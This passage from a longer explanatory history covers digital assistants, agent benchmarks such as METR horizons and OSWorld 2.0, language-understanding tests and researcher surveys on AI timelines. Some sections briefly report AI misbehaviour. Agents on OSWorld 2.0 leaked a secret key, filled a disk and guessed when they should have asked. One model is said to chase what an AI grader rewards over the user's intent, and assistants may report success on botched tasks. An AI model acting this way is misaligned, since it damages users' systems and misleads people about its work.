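The trainers made M capable but very hard to expand. Suppose a million people each made one request a day and each request took a trainer ten minutes. Facebook would need more than 20,000 trainers working eight-hour shifts unless the software learned to do most of the work. According to Quartz, M reached only about 2,000 people in California and never launched more widely. Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) quotes a statement in which the company said it had started the project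 to learn what people "needed and expected of an assistant".

Four months later Google demonstrated Duplex, a Google Assistant feature that phones businesses. It called a hair salon to make an appointment and a restaurant to ask for information, speaking with lifelike pauses and "umm"s. According to Gizmodo Australia, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it as fully automated.

By May 2019 Duplex was available on many phones in the United States, and Google confirmed to the *New York Times* that people started about 25% of the calls and stepped in on about 15% of those the software started. If both figures are right, the software handled 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%, of calls alone. In the newspaper's own tests, people completed three of the four successful bookings, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019), though four bookings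 are too few to contradict Google's figures.

People made some of the calls for reasons other than a failure of language. Android Authority (2019) reports that Google checked whether the customer's name sounded like a prank, whether the phone number was foreign and whether the restaurant was in a hotel, and gave doubtful cases to a person. But in one case Engadget describes, Duplex apparently misunderstood the conversation, missing cues that reservations were available. An assistant that handles 64% of calls in one narrow task, with people covering the rest, is useful, but it is much less capable than the demonstration suggested.

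### Intents and slots

The ordinary versions of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant had no staff to rescue them. They relied on a design that engineers call intents and slots, which works in four steps:

- A speech recogniser turns the sound into text.
- A classifier compares the text with a fixed list of things the assistant can do, called intents, and picks the most probable one.
- A second program looks for the details that this intent needs, called slots.
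- A dialogue script, written by hand, asks for any missing slot, runs the command and reads out a prepared reply.

When a user says "book a table for two at Rossi's on Friday", the classifier picks the intent BookRestaurant. The second program fills three of that intent's four slots, with Rossi's as the restaurant, two as the party size and Friday as the date. The time slot is still empty, so the script prompts the user with "For what time?" Once the user answers, the assistant sends all four values to a booking service.

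This looks like understanding, and it works well for a single command. It is also cheap, quick and predictable, so people trusted it with alarms and timers. Companies expected to broaden it by adding more intents, or by letting outside developers add them as "skills". They hoped that an assistant with enough skills could do almost anything.

This did not work partly because skills do not combine on their own. For a user to feed the result of one skill into another, a developer has to write that link by hand. An assistant with 100 skills has 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible ordered pairs and 970,200 possible sequences of three. Most are useless, but nobody knows in advance which ones users will want.

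Adding skills also makes requests harder to classify. "Play Frozen" is easy for an assistant that only plays music, but ambiguous for one that also handles films and audiobooks. If a request matches no intent on the list, the assistant either apologizes or wrongly assigns it to the nearest one.

Conversation causes the most trouble, because people constantly refer back to what they have already said. A user who rejects a restaurant with "no, somewhere more like the place we took Mum" has not named a restaurant, cuisine or price. A useful reply depends on which place that was and what she liked about it, and no slot holds that information. Developers could write a rule for this sentence, but not for every sentence like it. Adding skills lengthened the list of commands without giving the assistant a general way to interpret language.

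### One request in two systems

A man might tell his phone, "Find out when my sister's train gets in on Friday, book us a table near the station for half an hour later, and text her the address."

An intent-and-slot assistant has to choose one intent. If it picks BookRestaurant, it can fill in Friday and perhaps "near the station", but "half an hour later" is not a time, so it asks the man for one. He has to look up the train himself, and after the booking he has to give a new command to send the text. If the restaurant has no table at that time, the script ends.

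A language model can handle the request as a whole. Developers give the model a written description of each tool it may use, such as a message search, a restaurant booking service and a texting function, along with the inputs each one requires. The model writes a structured command, another program runs it, and the result goes back into the text the model reads before it writes its next command.

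The model searches the man's messages for his sister's train and finds that it arrives at 6:40. It adds thirty minutes and asks the booking service for a table for two near the station at 7:10. The service offers 7:30 instead. The model can accept, look elsewhere or check with the man, even though nobody wrote a script for that situation. Finally, it copies the restaurant's address into a text to the sister.

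Intents and slots remain in this process, since each tool still has a name and a list of inputs, but the model can now choose the order of the tools and carry information from one to the next. By June 2026 developers could also let a model operate software that had no such tools. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes a Google model that can call tools, search the web, and read and operate a screen.

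Assistants built on language models are more likely than the older ones to fail without the user noticing. When an older assistant could not handle a request, it usually apologised, so the user knew the task was not done. A language model might find a message about last month's train, book the wrong time and report success.

### Rebuilding Alexa and Siri

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Unlike Alexa and Siri, it could hold a conversation on almost any subject, though it could not set a timer or play a song. Amazon had begun laying off staff in its Alexa and devices division that month. *Amazon’s big plan to beat ChatGPT* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes Amazon as "caught flat-footed".

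Amazon said in 2023 that a more conversational Alexa was coming. It presented the new version, Alexa+, in February 2025, and by May just over 100,000 people had it, compared with about 600 million Alexa devices. The first version lacked several features from the presentation, including the use of other companies' apps such as the food delivery service Grubhub, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο CEO της Amazon αναφέρει ότι 100.000 χρήστες έχουν ήδη αποκτήσει*. Amazon opened Alexa+ to all its American customers in February 2026.

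Apple took about as long. It announced a new Siri in 2024 and was still working on it in January 2026, when it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini. Apple showed the result on 8 June. In News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026), a tester found that the first test version could use the phone's messages and calendar to answer questions such as when to cancel a hotel for a refund. It still misheard some non-American accents and did not answer questions about activity data in the Health app. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* called it "practical but plain". Apple released it to the public on 14 September, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). Google instead announced in 2025 that Gemini would replace Google Assistant on phones.

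Both companies therefore needed more than two years to turn an announcement into a general release, even though capable language models already existed. In an interview for TechRadar's *Alexa is done waiting for the agentic AI future*, Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa at Amazon, said that the vision had stayed the same but "the technology has held us back at times". That explanation fits the years before 2022 better than the years after, when much of the difficulty lay in connecting the models to other software. Liberal.gr describes this as one of the biggest problems at both companies, since the new assistants still had to set timers and read out messages. Amazon also had to keep old hardware working. Rausch's team spent 18 months rebuilding Alexa to run on 97% of the devices the company had ever shipped, a figure also reported in Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as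 company pushes AI assistant adoption* (2026).

### How many people use them

OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, or about one in seven people worldwide. In Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* from March 2026, an Amazon director said that "tens of millions" of members used Alexa+ and talked to it twice as much as before. Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the company, but it covers twelve months and is for a shopping chatbot that Amazon called Rufus until May. That figure can't be compared with a weekly count and is little guide to how many people use the voice assistant.

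Having 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users doesn't settle whether the average person has more conversations with bots than with their spouse, as Gartner forecast for 2020. If "the average person" means a typical one, most people still didn't use ChatGPT in a given week, and many who did may have used it only once or twice. If it means the arithmetic average, a minority who chat with bots all day could push the number of bot conversations above the number between spouses. An unmarried person meets the condition with a single chat. Gartner would have needed to specify how to judge the forecast, but 2020 was too early on any reading based on a typical married person.

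### How long a task they can finish

The number of users shows that people find assistants useful, but not how much work they can hand over. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system usually does worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to its results:

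chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as *t* grows. When *t* equals *h*, the system has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. Both horizons measure how long a person would take, not how long the system runs.

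In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though it later corrected its method and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is as far as METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

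The 80% horizon matters more to someone using an assistant, but even that may be too low a standard, since few people would keep a secretary who got one booking in five wrong. Office work also differs from METR's software tasks, which mostly come with clear instructions and everything needed to complete them. It often starts with a vague request and information scattered across several programs.

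### How reliably they do office work

*OSWorld*, an older benchmark, tests whether AI systems can operate a computer. Each task takes a person about two minutes, and the best models complete more than 80% of them. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded the individual steps as well as the result, and Claude Opus 5's score fell from 83.4% to 75.7%.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, comes much closer to what the old promises described. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the system has to claim back a user's travel expenses. It must read the company's instructions, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, find an employee number in an old report and fill in a clumsy web form. A new email arrives midway and changes the claim, and the system has to ask the user about an inconsistency before it submits anything.

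The researchers check an average of 27 points per task. A system gets partial credit for each point it gets right, but it completes the task only if it gets them all right. When they published their results in June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit. The completion rate matters more for an assistant, because an expense claim with the wrong amount may be worse than no claim. Each attempt cost about $72, or about $350 per completed task.

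The models had little trouble clicking buttons or writing code, but they forgot conditions the user had set, overlooked messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes. Some also caused damage. One published a secret access key together with a software project, and another filled the computer's disk with audio files.

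Success rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, but none of those that take longer than 163 minutes. Opus 4.7 is the successor to the model with the 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, yet it failed on much shorter office tasks, which shows that a time horizon does not mean a system can do any job of that length.

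Scores have risen since June, but it is hard to say by how much. In November 2026 the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, had two entries for Claude Opus 5 with the same listed settings. One showed the model completing 44.3% of the tasks and the other 31.4%. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Steel.dev, a site that tracks such scores, notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading. An August release of the benchmark had also changed both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the company's model set "a new frontier on computer and browser use". Steel.dev lists that model at 72.6%, but this is partial credit on a subset of the tasks, so it cannot be compared with the 20.6% from June. The best systems probably complete between three and five tasks in ten.

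An assistant also has to succeed repeatedly. In a test of financial analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, according to company figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and every attempt independent, that would require a success rate of about 91% per attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. At that rate, a user who asked the same question every weekday would get at least one wrong answer in more than a third of weeks.

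### Early, late and still open

The forecasts about conversation were only a few years early. Gartner had expected people to talk to bots constantly by 2020, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Anyone who judged from Alexa in 2021 that machines were still a decade away from holding a general conversation would have been wrong by more years than Gartner, in the opposite direction.

The forecasts about voice have held up much worse. People did start to have long conversations with machines, but mostly by typing. Gartner had treated better language understanding and a switch to voice as a single change, but only the first happened.

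AI assistants became able to do simple errands later than promised, and there is no clear date for when they did. In January 2026 Google said that Gemini could book restaurants and call shops to ask whether an item was in stock, as Eadicicco reports, which is close to what Pichai had shown in 2018. But assistants cannot yet act "autonomously on the user's behalf" on work that takes an hour or more. In May 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, estimated that most AI agents for multi-step tasks were accurate only 30% to 60% of the time, and set a goal of 90% for his own company's web agent. The OSWorld 2.0 scores of late 2026 are still below 90%, though the tasks are harder than those most people give an assistant.

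## Language-understanding benchmarks built to last, 2011 to 2026

OSWorld 2.0 followed a benchmark that had become too easy, and designers of language tests have had to replace their own work for the same reason several times since 2011. Anyone who publishes a hard benchmark implicitly forecasts that its tasks will stay hard for a while. These forecasts rarely include a date or a probability, unlike the ones people made about scores on MMLU and MATH, two benchmarks from 2020 and 2021. But many designers wrote down what they thought a machine would need to succeed, and later results show whether they were right.

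### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test. In a longer 2012 account, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that the Turing test depends on deception and that two judges can disagree about the same transcript. They wanted short questions that any adult could answer at once and a computer could mark.

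Their best-known question starts with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A program that always picks the first noun gets one version right and the other wrong, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing.

Levesque and colleagues also expected this design to defeat statistical methods. They argued that "having access to a large corpus of English text would likely not help much", and that a program would have to work out what was going on in the sentence. Shortly before the first contest, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz predicted in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* that a winning system would have enough common sense to help with planning, diagnosis and story understanding.

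At the 2016 contest, six systems answered 60 pronoun questions, mostly adapted from books and articles. The best scored 58%, and the organisers awarded no prize, according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives 57.1%, in 2018, as the first score above chance on the original collection of questions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that another system reached 72.5% in May 2019 and a third reached 90.1% that November.

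The system that scored 90.1% was a version of RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook had trained on a huge collection of text. Researchers had then trained it further on tens of thousands of similar pronoun questions. Levesque and colleagues were wrong about the method, since a large body of English text helped enormously. RoBERTa still fell slightly short of people, who score about 95%, and it might not have won the contest. The rules required at least 90% or a score within three points of the human annotators' agreement, whichever was higher. If the annotators' agreement was 95%, a winner would have needed 92%.

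Two of the test's designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, joined Kocijan in declaring it defeated. They concluded that it had been a poor measure of common sense, and they credited the people who had warned them. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had written to Davis that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

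The Metaculus question on weakly general AI is still open, and a system could meet its Winograd condition without having the common sense that the schemas were supposed to test.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, came out in April 2018 and combines nine existing tests of English sentences into one average score, so that a program built for a single task can't do well overall. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) also includes a separate set of diagnostic questions about particular features of language. One of them tests whether a system can handle a double negative. The system is given the sentences "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird" and has to say whether one follows from the other. The first follows from the second, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting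 still, but the second doesn't follow from the first.

Wang and colleagues wrote that solving GLUE was beyond "current models and methods". That was true, but they didn't say how long it would remain so. They also predicted that systems trained from scratch on each task would fall behind, because several of the tasks came with little training data. This was soon confirmed. The best system trained only on the tasks' own data scored 63.7, while OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and BERT 80.2. By early July 2019, XLNet, from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, had scored 88.4, above the human baseline of 87.1.

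Much the same team had already started on a replacement, *SuperGLUE*. They looked for tasks that were beyond existing systems but that most college-educated English speakers could solve. Most of the tasks came from about 30 proposals from other researchers. In one task, meant to test causal reasoning, a question gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. People got every question in their sample of this task right, while the team's best system got 73.8%.

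The team believed the gaps between people and machines would be "challenging to close", and expected significant progress to require substantive innovations in areas such as learning from few examples. Five months later Google's T5 model scored 88.9, less than a point below the human baseline of 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the baseline in January 2021. Whether this took substantive innovation is debatable. T5 was mainly a larger model trained on more text, but it learned from unlabelled text, which was also one of the areas the team had listed.

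### Humanity's Last Exam

The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions cover dozens of academic subjects. According to Scale AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents the exam as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind".

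One question in Humanity's Last Exam is about a small oval bone in hummingbirds, embedded in the tissue where a tail muscle attaches. Test-takers must say how many paired tendons the bone supports. Anyone who reads English well can understand the question, but few people know the answer. The exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning much more than language, and 14% of its questions also require reading a diagram or figure.

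The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. The exam's creators still thought it "plausible" that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The highest score by 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, so on those figures the forecast was slightly early. The forecast also shows that the creators didn't expect their exam to stay hard for long. They called it the "last" exam because they doubted anyone could write a much harder test of the same kind.

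Scores from February are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now lists the original exam among the "legacy evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and counts a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index instead. The exam's creators, as quoted by the University of Sydney (2026), said that a high score "would not alone suggest" that a model could do research independently or had reached AGI.

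| Benchmark | Launch | Best system at launch | Human baseline and its origin | Baseline passed | First known system to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2011; contest in 2016 | 58% at the contest | About 95%, the designers' rough figure | Nearly reached in November 2019, at 90.1% | RoBERTa came close |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 in the revised paper | 87.1, from paid crowd workers | By early July 2019 | XLNet, or possibly an earlier model |
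| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5, a BERT system | 89.8, from paid crowd workers and earlier studies | January 2021 | DeBERTa |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.3%, o1 | About 90% for experts in their own fields, as reported by Live Science | Not by February 2026, when the top score was 48.4% | None by then |

Scores rise so quickly partly because of how designers choose questions. SuperGLUE uses tasks that BERT did badly on, and Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models could already answer. Suppose a model gets each of 200 questions right half the time, at random. If a designer keeps only the questions it misses, about 100 remain and the model's launch score is zero, but the same model would score about 50% on its next attempt. Launch scores on such tests therefore understate what models can already do.

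### Right answers for the wrong reasons

By 2019 researchers had good evidence that models could score well on these tests without doing what the designers intended. Many of GLUE's questions test inference by giving a premise and a hypothesis and asking whether the hypothesis follows. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were looking for matching words instead of working out what each sentence meant, and they wrote a test called HANS to find out.

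HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs that cover three shortcuts:

- A model may accept any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor", but means the opposite.
- It may accept any unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.
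- It may accept any complete phrase or clause inside the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept.

BERT scored about 84% on the ordinary inference questions used in GLUE. On HANS, it was almost always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, BERT was right less than 20% of the time for each of the three types, compared with 50% for guessing.

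Adding similar sentences to BERT's training removed most of these errors, so the model could learn the distinction, but the original training questions had rarely required it. A follow-up study by McCoy, Min and Linzen in 2020 trained BERT on the original questions 100 times with small random differences. All 100 versions scored within about a point of each other on the ordinary test. On sentences that swapped subject and object, as in the doctor and actor example, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%, so the ordinary test score was almost useless for predicting which versions could tell who had paid whom.

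Other studies found that models could do well without reading the whole question. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple program the hypothesis but not the premise. It got 67% of the answers right on one popular data set and 53% on the one GLUE uses, while guessing would get about a third right on either. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as "nobody" or "never" in sentences meant to contradict the premise.

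Wang and colleagues checked their diagnostic questions for this problem, and similar programs scored only 33% and 36% on them, close to chance. That makes the diagnostic results more trustworthy than the main score. By July 2019 the best systems had passed the human baseline on GLUE, but the best diagnostic result was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

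The Winograd questions had clues too. According to Kocijan and colleagues, people can solve 37 of the standard 273 from simple associations. In one question, a tree has fallen through a roof in a storm, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs, not trees. A program that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would average about 57%, roughly the score of the first system to beat chance, in 2018. But the clues explain little of RoBERTa's 90.1%, because even if it got all 37 right, it must have answered about 89% of the other 236 correctly.

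Yanai Elazar and others argued in 2021 that the scoring was also too lenient because it gave credit for each half of a pair separately. A program that always answers "the trophy" would score 50%, but it would score zero if it had to get both versions right. When Elazar's team tightened the scoring and corrected for clues and extra training, the models they tested scored significantly lower. Kocijan and colleagues add that this analysis did not cover newer models without special training on pronoun questions.

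### Questions in the training data

Levesque and colleagues' claim about large collections of text applied only if nobody had posted the answers on the web. Davis then published the questions and answers online so that researchers could use them.

OpenAI checked how much this mattered for GPT-3, the 2020 model that came before ChatGPT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that 132 of the Winograd schemas were in the model's training text, though in a different format from the test. GPT-3 scored nearly 90% on the full set and only 2.6 points lower on the questions that the check did not flag, so having seen the questions accounted for little of its score.

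That result does not carry over to every benchmark or model. Companies have released far less about their training data since 2020, so outsiders usually can't repeat the check. Humanity's Last Exam keeps some questions private for this reason. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably memorised some of the public answers.

### Who sets the human baseline

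The human baselines for GLUE and SuperGLUE came largely from people doing small paid tasks online. For four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did a short training exercise and then answered a sample of the test questions. The team took the figures for the other four from earlier studies. Nangia and Bowman, who measured the GLUE baseline in 2019, called it a "conservative estimate" in their paper's title.

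People scored surprisingly low on some SuperGLUE tasks, given that educated adults are supposed to find them easy. They scored 80% on a task that involves deciding whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a sentence about nailing boards over windows. In another task, they read a paragraph and marked several possible answers to a question as true or false. They marked every answer correctly for only 52% of the questions.

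Careless workers may account for some of these errors, but a "wrong" answer can also be a reasonable disagreement with the answer key. On one yes-or-no reading task, the workers saw only a few examples, while models could train on 9,427 questions with answers. That is enough to learn how the annotators who wrote the key tended to decide doubtful cases, which can be part of the reason a model passes the baseline.

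Small differences from the human baseline mean very little because estimates of human performance are imprecise. The first single DeBERTa model to pass the SuperGLUE baseline did so by 0.1 points, but estimates of how well people do on Winograd questions range from about 95% in Kocijan and colleagues' paper to 100% in the SuperGLUE sample. GLUE's diagnostic baseline is more demanding because it came from six language researchers, but they answered questions about only 50 sentence pairs.

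### Can text alone teach meaning?

Better questions and baselines would fix many of these faults, but some critics saw a more basic problem. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) objected to presenting GLUE and SuperGLUE as general measures of language understanding, and to treating success on a handful of tasks as progress towards the whole ability.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They defined form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A language model's training data contains only the forms, so they concluded that the model can't learn how those forms relate to what speakers want to communicate.

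Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict how one of them replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. Its small talk is convincing, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so Bender and Koller think it can't give useful advice.

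They gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and it produced nonsense. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't refute the argument, because the web is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had seen only one couple's messages. But it makes the example a weaker practical test. If a system has read enough to answer nearly every such question, an observer can't use its answers to show that it lacks meaning.

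One reply is that text contains more information about the world than Bender and Koller allowed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello. They trained a small model only on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or that a board existed. From the model's internal activity, they could read off whether each square was empty or held a black or white piece, with an error rate of about 2%. When they changed that internal record, the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board. So a system trained only on symbols can reconstruct the situation behind them. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, and it is much less clear how far this extends to the bears and sticks in Bender and Koller's example.

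Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question the definition of meaning. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. Most people know what a quark or a mortgage is only from other words, and "unicorn" has a meaning even though unicorns don't exist. A model could learn such relations from text. A defender of Bender and Koller can answer that people connect at least some of their words to things they have seen and touched, and that the rest depend on those.

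The argument also applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020. Companies now train their main models on images as well as text, on people's ratings of the models' answers, and on code that the models can run to see the results. All of these connect words to something besides more words. Bender and Koller's claim was only about training on form, so even if it is correct, it does not show that current systems can't learn meaning.

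In 2022, NLP researchers were almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of 480 people by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, found that 51% of those who took a side agreed and 49% disagreed. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from other data, such as images, so some of the doubters objected only to training on text alone. The survey took place a few months before ChatGPT came out, and opinions may have changed since. Those who agreed were also not forecasting human-level understanding, which is a much higher bar.

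### What still goes wrong

Simple tests no longer reveal much about language understanding in the best models, as GPT-5's full marks for reading and writing suggest. Recent studies have instead tested whether models can do what they can explain, and whether they succeed consistently at tasks they have done once.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) describes gaps of the first kind. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then filled a gap in a short poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. A person who can explain the scheme that clearly would rarely make this mistake. This is a problem for benchmarks because a good explanation is strong evidence that a person can use an idea, but may be much weaker evidence that a model can. The models in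 this study are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how often the newest ones do this.

The best recent evidence on the second kind of gap comes from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants and asked each question repeatedly. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on all the variants in a family across repeated attempts. Weaker models fell much further, and one had an 80-point gap between the share of families it could sometimes solve and the share it solved reliably.

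Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, made up 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the remaining failures are not about language. Giving models more time to reason helped much more with text than with images. The results exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues only used starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June. Even among those, the failures are becoming rarer. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" over the previous six months. Only six of the 136 families are about common sense or cause and effect, so the test can't show whether the problems that Kocijan and colleagues described in 2022 remain.

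Working out what someone wants may be the hardest part of language for current models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a late November 2026 review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user meant it to do, a problem he had thought was over. This is one reviewer's opinion, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

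Such a failure may not be one of understanding. Mowshowitz also thinks that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, so it may understand the request and still pursue something else. The difference is important under Bender and Koller's definition, in which meaning depends on what the speaker intends, but a user who gets the wrong result can't easily tell whether the model misunderstood the request or pursued something else. The mistakes on OSWorld 2.0 are also ambiguous, because a model that ignores a condition the user set an hour earlier may have misunderstood it, forgotten it or given it too little weight.

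## What surveys of AI researchers and the public expected, 2016 to 2026

The designers of language benchmarks rarely put dates on their expectations. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when they expect HLMI and when they expect AI to do dozens of narrower tasks, some involving language. Michie surveyed his 67 computer scientists once, in 1972, but AI Impacts has run its survey four times with nearly identical questions, so its results show how expectations changed as language models improved.

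### Who answers the survey

AI Impacts invites every researcher it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 these venues were the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 they have also included three other conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI have no special reason to take part. AI Impacts also pays respondents, typically $50, to encourage busy or indifferent researchers to answer.

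AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, then removed the replies from people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | Years away |
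|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

With a response rate of 10%, the survey could be heavily biased, but the known biases probably make the HLMI date too late. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as the average to respond, and Grace and colleagues found that this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. These researchers have seen the newest systems, and the leaders of these companies expect faster progress than most experts do.

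### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

According to a popular saying, human-level AI is always twenty years away. If researchers' answers followed that pattern, the predicted wait would stay the same from one survey to the next. If researchers kept predicting the same date, the wait would shrink by one year every year.

From 2016 to 2022 the answers were close to the second pattern. The date moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, while the wait fell from 45 years to 38. (*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) and some other accounts give 2059 and 37 years for 2022, because they use figures from before AI Impacts improved its data cleaning.) The date then moved earlier by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023, and by another five years between then and December 2024.

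The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in the latest survey, about eight years later, so the saying does not describe these surveys. The latest figure is close to twenty, though, and if a survey in 2030 also gave 18 years, the saying would start to look right.

The obvious explanation for the large change is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the second and third surveys. Inviting researchers from four more venues does not seem to explain it, because they gave similar answers to those from the original two. HLMI has not arrived, so the new date of 2042 could still prove less accurate than 2061.

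A small part of the 2023 forecast can soon be checked. Grace and colleagues report that the combined answers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it has not arrived by then, that part will have a Brier score of 0.01, which is very good, though a forecast from anyone who thought HLMI impossible would score slightly better.

### Every task and every occupation

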